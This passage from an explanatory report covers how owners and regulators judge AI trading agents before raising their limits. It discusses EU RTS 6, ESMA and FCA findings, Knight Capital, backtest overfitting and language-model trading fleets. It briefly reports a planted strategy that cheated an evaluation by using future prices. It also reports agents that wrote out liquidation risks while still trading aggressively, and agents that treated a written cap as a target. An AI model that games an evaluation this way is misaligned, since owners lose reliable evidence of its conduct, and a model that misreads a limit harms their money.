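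If a pre-trade control blocks an order that the firm still wants to send, the firm can override the control only for that specific trade and only in exceptional circumstances. Risk management must verify the order, and a designated person must authorize it. Restricting each exception to one trade should stop a series of exceptions from becoming a permanent increase in the limit.

### Small changes and higher limits

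RTS 6 does not define a material change. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), published in February by ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, defines it as any modification that may alter an algorithm's behavior, risk profile or compliance. The briefing is non-binding, but national supervisors are likely to use it. It came after a review of pre-trade controls that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets.

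ESMA lists changes that should make a firm consider retesting an algorithm, including new decision rules, new instruments or venues, a different data feed or outside provider, retraining of a machine-learning component, and changed risk thresholds. So raising a limit is a reason to consider retesting, even if nothing else about the algorithm changes. That seems right, since an order for $250,000 of a thinly traded share can move the price in a way that an order for $5,000 doesn't.

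ESMA also warns that many minor recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. Suppose a developer retests an agent only when an update raises the share of its orders rejected by the checking software by more than one percentage point. Ten updates that each add half a point could then raise that share from 9% to 14% without a retest. The developer can prevent this by comparing each new version with the last fully tested one, rather than with the one just before it.

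Under ESMA's briefing, a system is engaged in algorithmic trading if software determines any parameter of an order, such as its timing, price or quantity, even if a trader approves every order. The definition therefore covers a language model that drafts a complete order for a trader to approve, but not one that only points out an opportunity to a trader, who then works out and enters the order by hand.

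ESMA wants trading, risk management and compliance staff to set pre-trade limits together. Traders shouldn't be able to override a hard block, even with someone else's consent, unless the firm first reviews the limit thoroughly. They also shouldn't be able to get around a block by splitting a large parent order into smaller child orders. Firms should apply size limits to both kinds of order and check the running total of the child orders against the parent. That last check would have caught the runaway orders at Knight.

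ESMA also advises firms to keep statistics on how often each control fires. For an AI agent, those statistics count the blocked orders that make up much of its conduct record, so a firm that follows the advice will already be collecting the evidence it needs to decide whether to promote the agent.

ESMA acknowledges that neither RTS 6 nor the directive behind it specifically addresses AI. It asks supervisors to look at how firms account for AI in their annual self-assessments, and says firms should be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. When firms set pre-trade controls, they should also consider whether the signals behind the orders come from a system that can give different outputs for the same input, as language models can. ESMA doesn't say how much tighter the controls should then be.

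### What trading firms do

The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined how ten firms that trade with their own money apply RTS 6. It found that they generally released algorithms slowly and in phases. Some sent small pilot trades to the live market and examined them closely before going further. In line with the recital, many gave an algorithm entering a new market the same review as a newly written one, even if it had run elsewhere for years. At some firms, a senior person approved each stage, and the firm kept evidence of the approval.

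The better firms also guarded against staff misjudging their own changes. Most had a written definition of a material change. Some required a senior manager to approve every change, material or not, and some later checked whether changes classed as minor were in fact material. These later checks matter a good deal if an algorithm loses its raised limits after a material change, because the developer then has a reason to call the change minor.

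The weaker firms had out-of-date policies or no clear definition of a material change, and some gave their boards no information about deployments. In some cases it was unclear who was responsible for the pre-trade controls. The most relevant finding for AI agents is that some firms using other companies' algorithms didn't understand well how those had been developed, and that firms using them relied on the vendor's own simulation tests. Almost everyone who builds a trading agent on a commercial language model is in that position, but under RTS 6 the firm is still fully responsible.

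The FCA's review doesn't report how long firms kept algorithms at pilot size, or what results led them to raise the limits. Raising limits in stages is evidently common, but firms keep their thresholds private.

### The American rules

The main US rule, Rule 15c3-5, had been in effect for about a year when Knight failed. It regulates brokers' access to the market. RTS 6 does too, but it also regulates how a firm tests and releases its trading algorithms. Rule 15c3-5 has no counterpart to Article 8 of RTS 6. The SEC still faulted Knight for how it deployed code, under the rule's general requirement for controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. Knight paid $12 million to settle what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

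Both systems require an annual review, and the US rule also requires the broker's chief executive to certify each year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but nobody noticed that it mistakenly stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply.

The review behind that certificate had a more serious flaw. Knight's compliance staff had largely listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked. They didn't consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, so they had no chance to notice that a control was missing. An owner who reviews an agent once a year by checking only that its existing limits still work could make the same mistake.

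Like RTS 6, the US rule sets no standard of evidence for raising a threshold. A broker must set appropriate thresholds and can revise them when it judges that different ones have become appropriate.

US regulators' guidance on the models banks use does not cover AI agents. The Federal Reserve and two other bank regulators issued the current version on 17 April 2026, replacing guidance from 2011. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks are to rely on their own risk management for these systems. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the exclusion in May and said she expected other risk-management practices to fill the gap, as reported in Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*.

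The exclusion is unfortunate because parts of the guidance would suit trading agents well. Banks generally validate a model before they first use it. If they urgently need it sooner, the guidance suggests limiting its use or monitoring it more closely until validation is complete. It also recommends further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original purpose, and covers validating vendor models. The guidance is not enforceable, even for models within its scope.

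The OCC, which supervises national banks and was one of the three regulators, partly filled the gap in November with a framework for its examiners. The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) takes its title from the term that a recent executive order uses in place of artificial intelligence. Its main idea is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure grow, however sophisticated the technology. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. A summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that banks may reassess each use when a material change occurs, and that the framework creates no new requirements for them.

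### When an agent's record should start again

An AI trading agent has more parts that can change than SMARS did, and someone other than its developer controls several of them. Whether its track record still applies after an update depends on what the update changed.

A new model version is the clearest case for starting again. In the ReguSim experiment, some models broke the same rules about twice as often as others. A newer version from the same company may well behave better, but the old version's record can't confirm that.

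Changes to prompts are harder to classify. In the tests before DX Terminal Pro, moving a single sentence changed the agents' reasoning, and a developer might easily have logged that edit as formatting. It seems safest to treat every prompt change as possibly material until a test suggests otherwise.

A new tool can expose an agent to a kind of loss that its track record doesn't cover. If an agent could only buy shares for cash, a spotless year is no evidence of how it would use a tool for selling options. Data feeds can also cause losses, as Knight found in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept generating quotes from leftover test data after a weekend drill and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

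| What changed | What the old record still supports | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The software that enforces the limits, if nobody altered it | Return to the starting limit and repeat all tests |
| Prompt | The same, and some of what the owner knows about the model | Replay past decisions, and return to the starting limit if behavior shifts |
| Tools | Conduct with the old tools | Keep the old limits for old tools, set a low one for the new tool, and replay past decisions |
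| Data feed | Conduct when the data are sound | Run both feeds side by side before switching |
| The limit itself | Conduct at the old size | Raise it in steps |

Going back to an earlier version also counts as a change. At Knight, the fault was in the old code, which staff had assumed was safe. If a developer updates an agent's model and prompt together and then restores only the old prompt, the new model runs with the old prompt, a combination that has never traded.

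The simplest policy would be to reset the record to zero after every change, but it is expensive. Suppose the owner wants T days of trading without any change before considering a higher limit, and changes arrive at random, once every m days on average. The expected wait is

m × (e<sup>T/m</sup> − 1)

With T at 90 days and a change every 30 days on average, the owner should expect to wait about 573 days, or roughly 19 months. With a change every 90 days on average, the wait falls to about 155 days. How much trading is enough to show good conduct is a separate calculation, but the agent can't qualify if changes keep restarting the clock.

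The developer also cannot always avoid changes by leaving the agent alone. AI in Testing Daily's *Deterministic Controls for AI Testing Infrastructure* (2026) reported in November that GitHub had retired three models, including Claude Opus 5, from the business plans of its coding assistant. Set-ups tied to the retired names would stop working, while switching to the suggested replacements would invalidate earlier test results. The developer of a trading agent faces the same choice if a vendor withdraws the agent's model.

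A strict reset would also discourage maintenance. A developer who would lose three months of track record by fixing a bug may leave it in place or fix it without reporting the change.

The owner could instead let some of the old version's evidence carry over to the new one. Before switching, the developer can run both versions on the same live data, sending the new version's orders to the checking software but not to the market. Language models vary from run to run, so their trades won't match exactly, and the owner should compare how often the software rejects each version's orders and how large their positions become. This test can't show how the new version responds to losing real money or to an order that only partly fills. The new version would therefore still need a period of small pilot trades, but if those go well, the owner could reasonably restore the old limit faster than the first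 time.

This works only if the owner knows which version placed each order. RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to identify the algorithm responsible for each order. For an agent, the broker-side log should also record the model version, prompt, tools and data source in use. If several copies of the agent are running, the log should record these details for each copy, because Knight's fault began on one of eight servers.

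## Judging a trading algorithm by its profits: the Quantopian study

Once an agent's owner has confirmed from the log that a single, unchanged version placed all the orders, the owner can check how much those orders earned. Few trading firms publish what they know about judging algorithms by profit, so much of the public evidence comes from Quantopian, a Boston company that collected algorithms from outsiders in the 2010s and tried to pick the ones that would make money.

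### Funding strangers' algorithms

Quantopian started in 2011 and gave anyone with a browser free market data and software for writing trading algorithms. Users could run a backtest, which calculates what an algorithm would have earned over some past period. Bloomberg Businessweek reported totals of about 300,000 users and more than 12 million backtests.

The company also ran a hedge fund that traded the algorithms it selected. Fortune (2016) reported that the investor Steven Cohen promised it up to $250 million in July 2016, when the site had 85,000 members. *Steven Cohen Just Gave Millions to Crowd-Sourcing Hedge Funders* (Shen, 2017) reported that by April 2017 the fund had allocated tens of millions of dollars to more than 15 algorithms, and that one author had about $3 million to manage. Authors kept ownership of their algorithms and received 10% of the net profits.

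Harvard's *Crowdsourcing Alpha* notes that Quantopian didn't look at the code of the algorithms in its portfolio. It had to judge them by their trades and returns.

### What happened to 888 algorithms

The usual summary of a profit record is the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns. An agent that beats a savings account by 10% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10%, has an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.

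In *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016), four Quantopian employees tested whether a high Sharpe ratio in a backtest predicted good results afterwards. For 888 algorithms from the platform, they compared the backtest with at least six months of performance on later data, which the algorithm's author couldn't have used when writing it.

The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. Volatility (how much returns vary) and maximum drawdown predicted later performance better, as did features of how the algorithm built its portfolio, such as whether it hedged. Machine-learning models trained on many such features together explained 17% of the variation among algorithms left out of the training data. A portfolio chosen using those models did significantly better than one made up of the algorithms with the highest backtest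 Sharpe ratios.

Some of this weakness comes from the short later period. Over six months, luck alone gives an annualized Sharpe ratio a standard deviation of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 1, even knowing them exactly would explain only about a third of the variation in six-month results. But 2.5% is far below a third, and the 17% shows that the backtests contained useful information that the Sharpe ratio did not capture.

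Wiecki and colleagues also found that the more backtests an author had run on a strategy, the further its later results fell short of its backtests. Suppose an author tries 40 versions of a rule that buys shares after a fall, each with a different waiting period, and keeps the version that earned the most. That version may have come out ahead only because its waiting period happened to suit a few days in the past. One user told Bloomberg Businessweek that he had run more than 30,000 backtests in four years.

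Professionals have the same problem. Alpha Architect (2018) describes a study of 215 strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The study found that the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% between the backtest and live trading.

Quantopian's fund began well, returning 1.93% after fees in the first quarter of 2016, against 0.8% for the S&P 500. According to Harvard, the chief executive, John Fawcett, warned that the period was too short to get excited about. The fund stopped trading at the start of 2020, and Fawcett later said that it had underperformed. The company took down its community platform on 14 November that year, according to eFinancialCareers' *Howls of pain as quant site 'unexpectedly' shuts down* (2020), and Fawcett and some of the staff moved to the broker Robinhood.

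It may still be possible to select good algorithms from a crowd, even though the fund failed. The fund could use only strategies that fitted its investing style, and many of the others could not absorb much money.

### How long a profit record has to be

Fawcett's warning can be made exact. Bailey and López de Prado, in *The Sharpe ratio efficient frontier*, worked out how many returns an investor needs before concluding that a Sharpe ratio is above some threshold. They call this the minimum track record length:

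MinTRL = 1 + [1 − γ<sub>3</sub>SR + ((γ<sub>4</sub> − 1)/4) SR<sup>2</sup>] × [Z / (SR − SR<sub>0</sub>)]<sup>2</sup>

- MinTRL is the number of returns needed, so with monthly returns it is a number of months.
- SR is the observed Sharpe ratio per period. For monthly returns, it is the annual ratio divided by √12.
- SR<sub>0</sub> is the threshold the agent has to beat, also per period. A threshold of zero asks only whether the agent does better than the risk-free rate.
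- γ<sub>3</sub> is the skewness of the returns. It is zero if gains and losses are symmetrical, and negative if the occasional extreme result tends to be a loss.
- γ<sub>4</sub> is the kurtosis, which measures how common extreme returns are. For a normal distribution (the bell curve) it is 3.
- Z depends on the confidence required. For 95% it is 1.645.

An agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 and normally distributed monthly returns has a monthly ratio of 1/√12, or 0.289. The first bracket comes to 1.042 and the second, squared, to 32.5, so the owner needs 1 + 1.042 × 32.5, or about 35 months of returns. For an annual ratio of 2, the same calculation gives between 10 and 11 months.

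The wait is longer when returns are negatively skewed. The table uses figures from *The Sharp Razor* (López de Prado, 2017), whose skewed example has a skewness of −0.72 and a kurtosis of 5.78.

| Observed annual Sharpe ratio | Years needed, normal returns | Years needed, skewed returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.02 | 12.30 |
| 1 | 2.90 | 3.62 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

A Sharpe ratio above zero is also a low standard, since an owner could expect that from an index fund over the long run. If the threshold is an annual ratio of 0.5, an agent with a ratio of 1 needs more than 11 years of normally distributed monthly returns to show that it beats the threshold.

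Even these figures are optimistic, because the formula starts from the observed ratio. An agent whose true ratio is 1 will show a lower one after 35 months, and so fail the test, about half the time. It would need to trade for roughly six and a half years to have an 80% chance of passing. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists neglect of this problem among five common errors in using the ratio.

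Measuring returns more often barely shortens the track record an agent needs, even if it trades every five minutes. With daily returns instead of monthly ones, the 2.90 years in the table become 2.71. The owner doesn't know the agent's average return, and it takes calendar time for that average to stand out from the ups and downs. Frequent trading shortens the wait only if it raises the Sharpe ratio, for instance because the agent makes many independent bets.

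The agent in the opening example had traded for three months. It would need an annual Sharpe ratio of about 3.35 to pass the test on daily returns in that time. Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, does not expect true ratios to be much above 2.5, so an agent that passed after three months would probably have been lucky as well as skilled.

Updates lengthen the wait. If a change that restarts the record comes once a year on average, the waiting-time formula given earlier implies an expected wait of more than 17 years for 35 uninterrupted months. Few owners of language-model agents will ever have a profit record long enough to pass.

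### Picking the best of many agents

All of this assumes that the owner chose the agent before seeing its results. A developer who shows the owner only the best of 20 agents inflates the profit record, just as with the conduct record earlier. If none of the agents has any skill, so that every true Sharpe ratio is zero, the expected ratio of the best one is approximately

(1/√n) × [(1 − γ) Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/k) + γ Φ<sup>−1</sup>(1 − 1/(ke))]

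Here k is the number of agents and n the number of returns for each. Φ<sup>−1</sup>(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577), and e is about 2.718. With a year of daily returns, the best of 20 agents has an expected annual Sharpe ratio of about 1.9, and the best of 100 has about 2.5. After three months, the expected ratio for the best of 20 is about 3.8, which is above the 3.35 that a single agent needed to pass the test.

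The formula assumes that the agents' returns are independent. Twenty slightly different copies of one agent count as fewer than 20 attempts, so the inflation would be smaller.

Backtesting can produce a winner even faster, because a computer can run hundreds of backtests in an afternoon. *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (2014) proves that a fairly small number of attempts is enough to produce an impressive result. According to LeCompte, anyone who tries 45 or more versions of a strategy on five years of data is almost certain to find one with a Sharpe ratio of 1, even if its expected ratio afterwards is zero.

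Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for this by raising the threshold. The investor checks whether the winner's Sharpe ratio beats the one expected from the best of the same number of unskilled attempts, rather than whether it beats zero. The new threshold can be very high. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had counted 545 trials by the time it evaluated its main strategies on 139 days of returns. For one of them, it calculated a threshold of 0.26 per day, or about 4.1 a year, and all the strategies fell far below that.

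Language models add to the problem because an agent that proposes, tests and refines its own strategies may run dozens of backtests before its operator sees a single result. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, built a system that records every attempt and raises the threshold for approval as attempts accumulate. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 searched for strategies in US shares and exchange-traded funds, with up to 100 candidates per search. The system rejected every strategy they found but approved simple buy-and-hold portfolios, so it was possible to pass.

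Gencay also planted a strategy that cheated by using future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed all the statistical tests for luck, which weren't designed to detect cheating. Live trading prevents this kind of cheating because future prices aren't available yet.

An owner who has the results of all 20 agents can estimate how good the winner really is. Pav compared several methods in simulations and found that the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner's ratio towards the average of the group, was the most accurate across many realistic settings. With annual ratios and one year of data, it multiplies the winner's lead over the average by

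s = 1 − (k − 2)/D

where D is the sum of the squared distances between each agent's ratio and the average, and s is set to zero if the formula makes it negative. Suppose the 20 agents average 0.3, the winner has 2.5, and D is 30. Then s is 1 − 18/30, or 0.4, and the estimate for the winner is 0.3 + 0.4 × 2.2, or about 1.2. This is still a good ratio, but it is less than half of what the developer would have put in the sales pitch.

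The correction requires the results of the agents that performed worse, which a developer may have deleted. The owner's simplest protection is to choose one agent now and judge it only on its future results.

### Small gains and a rare large loss

Besides getting lucky, an agent without skill can produce steady profits by taking a risk that rarely leads to a loss. Foster and Young (2007) show in *The Hedge Fund Game* how a fund manager with no skill could copy the returns of a very good one.

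Suppose the manager has $100 million and wants to report a 10% gain. He sells options that pay out $110 million if the share index falls below a certain level by a certain date. He chooses the level so that the buyers pay him $10 million. He now has $110 million, exactly enough to cover the payout. If the index stays above the level, he keeps the $110 million and reports the 10% gain. If it falls below, he loses the whole fund.

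At a fair price, ignoring interest, the chance of ruin is 1 in 11, or about 9%. On average the manager gains nothing, because a 10-in-11 chance of $110 million is worth $100 million. But if he repeats the trade every year, the chance of ten good years in a row is (1/1.1)<sup>10</sup>, or 38.6%, so more than a third of managers who tried this would have a perfect ten-year record.

The same trick is even less likely to fail if the agent aims for smaller gains. At 1% a month, the agent has a 97% chance of getting through three months and a 71% chance of getting through 35. Its returns never vary until the crash, so until then its Sharpe ratio is infinite. Correcting for skewness doesn't help, because the correction uses the skewness of the returns so far, which don't include the crash.

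Foster and Young examined the usual ways of discouraging such managers, including delayed bonuses, a requirement to invest their own money, and fines for poor results. None of these separates the skilled from the unskilled. A fine large enough to keep out unskilled managers who don't mind risk also keeps out the skilled ones. *Rewarding trading skills without inducing gambling* (2015) reaches a more hopeful conclusion and proposes long-term contracts that deter hidden risks by changing the manager's pay dates as results accumulate. Such contracts might influence a developer who takes a share of the profits, but it is hard to see how they would influence the agent.

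Foster and Young point out that a manager may sincerely believe he can outsmart the market, and that investors then lose just as much as if he had meant to deceive them. Similarly, a firm that tests many agents and promotes those with the smoothest profits will tend to select agents that take hidden risks, even if none was designed to.

Hedge fund investors often see only gains and losses, but the owner of an AI trading agent can see every position in the broker's statements. The owner can use them to calculate what the account would lose if the market fell 20% overnight, which could reveal within minutes a risk that years of profits had hidden. The owner can also block the sale of options with a hard limit.

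### Real advantages that fade

An agent may also have a real advantage and then lose it. The largest study of AI-driven hedge funds, *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management* (Chen, Sialm and Xu, 2026), suggests that this is common. It covered 7,896 US hedge funds, with performance data from 2005 to 2024, and used the funds' own strategy descriptions to identify those that relied on AI for predictions and trading signals.

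The National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that the AI-driven funds beat the others by about half a percentage point a month before 2017. After that, the difference was statistically indistinguishable from zero, and even early adopters lost their lead. The AI-driven funds also beat other funds run by the same adviser by about 0.35 percentage points a month, so the advantage probably came from the strategies and not just from better firms.

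Half a point a month is a large advantage, and an investor who watched it for several years up to 2016 could have had good statistical grounds for believing in it, but those grounds would have been of little use from 2017 onwards. This is a problem for an agent's owner, because competitors can find the same trades while the owner waits three years for proof.

The study also measured how closely the funds' returns moved together. The average correlation was 0.021 between pairs of AI-driven funds and 0.124 between pairs of other funds, where 1 would mean that they moved in lockstep and 0 that they were unrelated. This offers only limited reassurance that AI traders won't all make the same mistake. The August 2025 draft of the paper reported that AI funds moved together more than others did, so the result may depend on choices in the analysis. The AI-driven funds made up only about 2.7% of the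 sample in 2023 and had about $12 billion in 2024. Most of the period predates trading agents built on language models, and separate firms with their own methods are a poor guide to how ten copies of one agent would behave.

### What profit can add to a promotion

A profitable quarter is weak evidence of skill. An agent with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1 makes money in about 69% of quarters, and one with no skill does so in about 50%. If the owner thought beforehand that one agent in five was that good and the rest had no skill, a profitable quarter should raise the estimate from 20% to about 26%. It is also a mistake to dismiss an agent after one bad quarter, since a good one loses money in almost a third of quarters.

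The owner may still have to cut the limit after a loss, even without proof that the agent lacks skill. That decision depends on how much more the owner can afford to lose.

Three months of returns give a much better estimate of volatility than of the Sharpe ratio. With 63 normally distributed daily returns, the margin of error (one standard error) is about 9% of the volatility, while for the annual Sharpe ratio it is about 2 points. If the agent's $50,000 typically gains or loses $500 in a day, the owner can expect daily swings of around $2,500 at $250,000 and decide whether that is tolerable before raising the limit. The owner has to check the statements for hidden risks first, because an agent that sells options will show low volatility until a crash.

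Profits may not grow in proportion to the limit either, since larger orders can move prices. The owner can test this by raising the limit to $75,000 and comparing the prices the agent gets with those it got before. Trading costs can be measured on every order, so a few weeks may be enough to see whether they are rising.

Profit can therefore help the owner decide how much to raise the agent's limits next, or decide against raising them because costs are using up the returns. It shouldn't shorten the period of clean conduct the owner requires, which has to be calculated separately.

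## What fleets of language-model traders did in 2025 and 2026

A single agent needs years to build a convincing profit record, but a fleet of thousands can show within weeks how agents respond to their settings and limits. DX Research Group, a laboratory that builds trading agents, ran two such fleets in 2026, and Barton and colleagues published the laboratory's record of both fleets in September. They were measuring their own systems, but most of the results are unflattering, and they list three earlier findings they had to retract.

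### One fleet with real money, one mostly without

The first fleet was DX Terminal Pro, a 21-day event in which 3,505 agents traded their users' cryptocurrency. They bought and sold 12 memecoins, tokens that have no business behind them and trade on popularity. Users adjusted five sliders and wrote strategies, but only the agents could choose trades. Every agent ran the same Qwen model, and the developers did not change the model, the prompt template or the checking software during the event, so all the trades came from one version of the system.

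Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account ended with about half of what its user put in. Yet users together withdrew 92% of the currency they deposited, so the losses were very uneven.

The second fleet, DXAP, started on 8 June. By 15 August its users had created between 500 and 599 agents, depending on which ones are counted, with around 100 active at a time. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of an asset and never expire. A trader puts down a deposit and can hold a position several times larger. At 5 times leverage, $1,000 supports a $5,000 position, and a 20% fall in the asset's price would use up the whole deposit. The exchange forcibly closes the position before that happens, which is called liquidation.

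Most DXAP agents had $10,000 of simulated money and traded at live prices. Six users also traded real money, in positions of $14 to $2,000. Barton and colleagues analyze the simulated and real trades together, so their findings about DXAP mainly describe simulated trading.

This fleet also lost money. By 26 July its closed positions had lost $217,000, or $148,000 before fees. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for a sample of retail traders on the same exchange.

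### What simulated trading leaves out

The comparison with retail traders probably overstates how well the agents did. DXAP's simulation filled every order at the current price, but real orders often fill at a slightly worse price, which is called slippage. The simulation also left out funding, the regular payments between buyers and sellers of perpetual futures. It liquidated losing positions later than the real exchange would have, so Barton and colleagues expect liquidations under real rules to come earlier and be larger.

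Research papers often have similar gaps. Xia and colleagues found that only 47 of 80 studies that tested complete trading agents reported explicit transaction costs. Readers of the other 33 can't tell whether the profits would remain after fees.

Owners may also choose riskier settings with simulated money than they would with their savings, so the DXAP agents may have taken more risk than they would have with real accounts.

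A simulated record is useful evidence of what an agent decides, such as how much it borrows or whether it follows an instruction, but poor evidence of what those decisions would earn. If part of the three-month record in the opening example came from a simulated account, the developer should label those trades, and the owner should leave them out of the profit record.

### Where the leverage came from

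The leverage DXAP agents chose depended mostly on how users had set them up. Each step up the five-level risk slider raised leverage by 0.425 on average, so moving from the lowest level to the highest added about 1.7. Lasting differences between agents accounted for 60% of the variation in leverage. When a user specified a leverage in the written strategy, the agent usually stayed close to it.

The agents did not adjust their leverage to recent price volatility. Barton and colleagues sorted 6,400 closed positions into six equal groups by how much prices had varied in the 24 hours before the agent opened the position. The median leverage was 5 in every group.

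| Market before the trade | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Typical one-day move, as a share of the deposit | Positions liquidated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calmest sixth | 0.31% | 5 | 8% | 0.7% |
| Second | 0.49% | 5 | 12% | 2.2% |
| Third | 0.70% | 5 | 17% | 4.6% |
| Fourth | 0.94% | 5 | 23% | 3.9% |
| Fifth | 1.22% | 5 | 30% | 3.6% |
| Wildest sixth | 1.75% | 5 | 43% | 4.3% |

The fifth column comes from the fleet's records. The fourth is hourly volatility multiplied by √24, to get a typical daily move, and then by 5, for the leverage. To match the calmest group's risk, an agent in the most volatile markets would have needed leverage of about 0.9.

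A leverage cap of 5 times would not have restrained the typical agent here, which would have earned a clean conduct record while taking almost six times as much risk in some markets as in others. Barton and colleagues propose that the software handling the orders should scale leverage to recent volatility. An owner could apply the same idea to a share-trading agent by lowering its position limit when the shares it trades become more volatile.

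Of 205 liquidations, 128 (62%) came from agents that followed a momentum strategy, which bets that recent price moves will continue, and had the trading-frequency slider at its maximum. That combination accounted for about 11% of positions, which implies that roughly 18% of its positions ended in liquidation, compared with about 1.4% of the rest. The losses came from 70 different agents, so they weren't all caused by one faulty agent. Momentum agents with a lower frequency setting closed 411 positions with no liquidations.

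Users chose these settings themselves, so the comparison doesn't prove that the frequency slider caused the liquidations. Those who set it to the maximum may also have written more reckless strategies. Either way, an owner could have learned very little about level 5 from a clean record at level 4, so a one-step change in a slider deserves the same caution as an edited prompt.

### Warnings and automatic exits

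The laboratory tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate and write down how far the price could move before a liquidation. The agents did so in 45% of the turns in which they opened a position, but chose the same sizes as before. They were liquidated in 5.8% of cases when they wrote the distance down, against 1.2% when they didn't. Barton and colleagues think that agents mention the distance mainly when they are already planning an aggressive trade. A reviewer should therefore be wary of giving an agent credit for acknowledging the risks in its log.

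Automatic exits worked better. One version gave each new position a stop order that closed it after a 2% loss and a target order that closed it after a 4% gain. This improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, or about $20 on $5,000. About 60% of the improvement came from preventing liquidations, and the rest came from ordinary positions, which agents often held too long. About 43% of all positions were up by at least 3% at some point in their first 24 hours, but almost half of those closed at a loss.

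These exits reduced the losses, but none of the 16 exit rules the laboratory compared produced a profit on average. The benefit may be smaller with real money, because a stop in a falling market often fills below its intended price.

A stop also has to reach the exchange. During one 48-hour period, a quota error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. An owner who relies on stops should check for them in the broker's records, or use software that opens a position only if the stop is submitted with it.

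Written instructions can still have a large effect. Wang (2026) ran 91 backtests with six models in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Adding a prompt rule to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets cut a GPT-based agent's stock allocation by about 30 percentage points in all six paired comparisons.

But a model can misread a written limit. In tests before DX Terminal Pro opened, Barton and colleagues told agents to "allocate up to 33%" to a token. Agents treated the figure as a target, and some kept trading to get back to it, paying a 2.3% fee each time. A ceiling in an owner's prompt could therefore lead a cautious agent to take a bigger position than it would have without one.

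### Many accounts, one token

On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active DX Terminal Pro accounts bought a token called FEET within one hour. At the peak, agents made 441 purchases in a minute, all with real money.

The agents could not communicate with each other, but they read the same market data, and each purchase raised the volume and momentum that the next agents saw. Their shared model and prompt template probably also made their reactions more alike, though Barton and colleagues could not separate these causes.

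Agents also sold together. The laboratory counted 3,878 occasions when at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes. The largest involved 438 sales, with a median gap of 9.5 seconds between them. An agent that relied on a stop-loss order could have had hundreds of sales ahead of its own.

The accounts' holdings also became more alike. For an average pair of accounts, the overlap rose from 30% to 47% of the tokens that either held. But about 93% of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it, so different settings and existing positions still produced some disagreement.

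All of those 1,544 accounts could have been within their own limits. If each had spent $1,000, together they would have put about $1.5 million into one small token in an hour. An individual owner can't see the other accounts, so the platform or broker would have to set a combined limit. The owner can at least cap the agent's orders at a small share of recent trading volume, which makes the position easier to sell.

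Simulated accounts can't reveal this problem in full. A simulated purchase doesn't move the market price, so it can't attract the next agent.

### Results that did not last

The DXAP agents that did best in one period were not reliably the best in the next. Barton and colleagues found a correlation of 0.018 between the agents' rankings in the two periods, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. Judging by its p-value, this comparison covered only about 25 agents, too few to rule out moderate persistence. A second test, apparently with several hundred observations, gave a correlation of 0.07. Any persistence was therefore probably weak, and a firm that gave more money to last month's winners would probably have done little better than one that picked agents at random.

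Luck produced large differences even between identical agents. Copies of one prompt template ended about $3,500 apart. In another comparison, the laboratory ran the same set-up on schedules 15 minutes apart, and one copy lost $88 while the other made $21. If a developer's new version beats the old one by $1,000, the difference may be due to luck.

Wang found the same in backtests. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models in the 2026 test period were 8.7 points apart. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for the overall market and broad styles such as growth shares.

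A large number of trades does not solve this. If an agent buys 40 technology shares on a morning when the whole sector rises, those purchases amount to one good bet. Barton and colleagues, whose 6,400 positions came from only 47 days, therefore treat the market day as the unit of evidence. When they treated each position as independent, their margins of error were about 2.5 times too narrow, which is equivalent to overstating the number of independent observations about sixfold.

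By this standard, the agent in the opening example has about 63 observations from its three months, no matter how often it traded. The same caution probably applies to its conduct, because an agent that misunderstands a rule in the morning may break it all day.

### Alpha Arena and the Hong Kong trial

Public contests have attracted far more attention than fleet studies. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. Its first season gave six models $10,000 each in real money to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. The season ended on 3 November 2025, after about 17 days. All the models had the same prompt, and each made a decision every two or three minutes.

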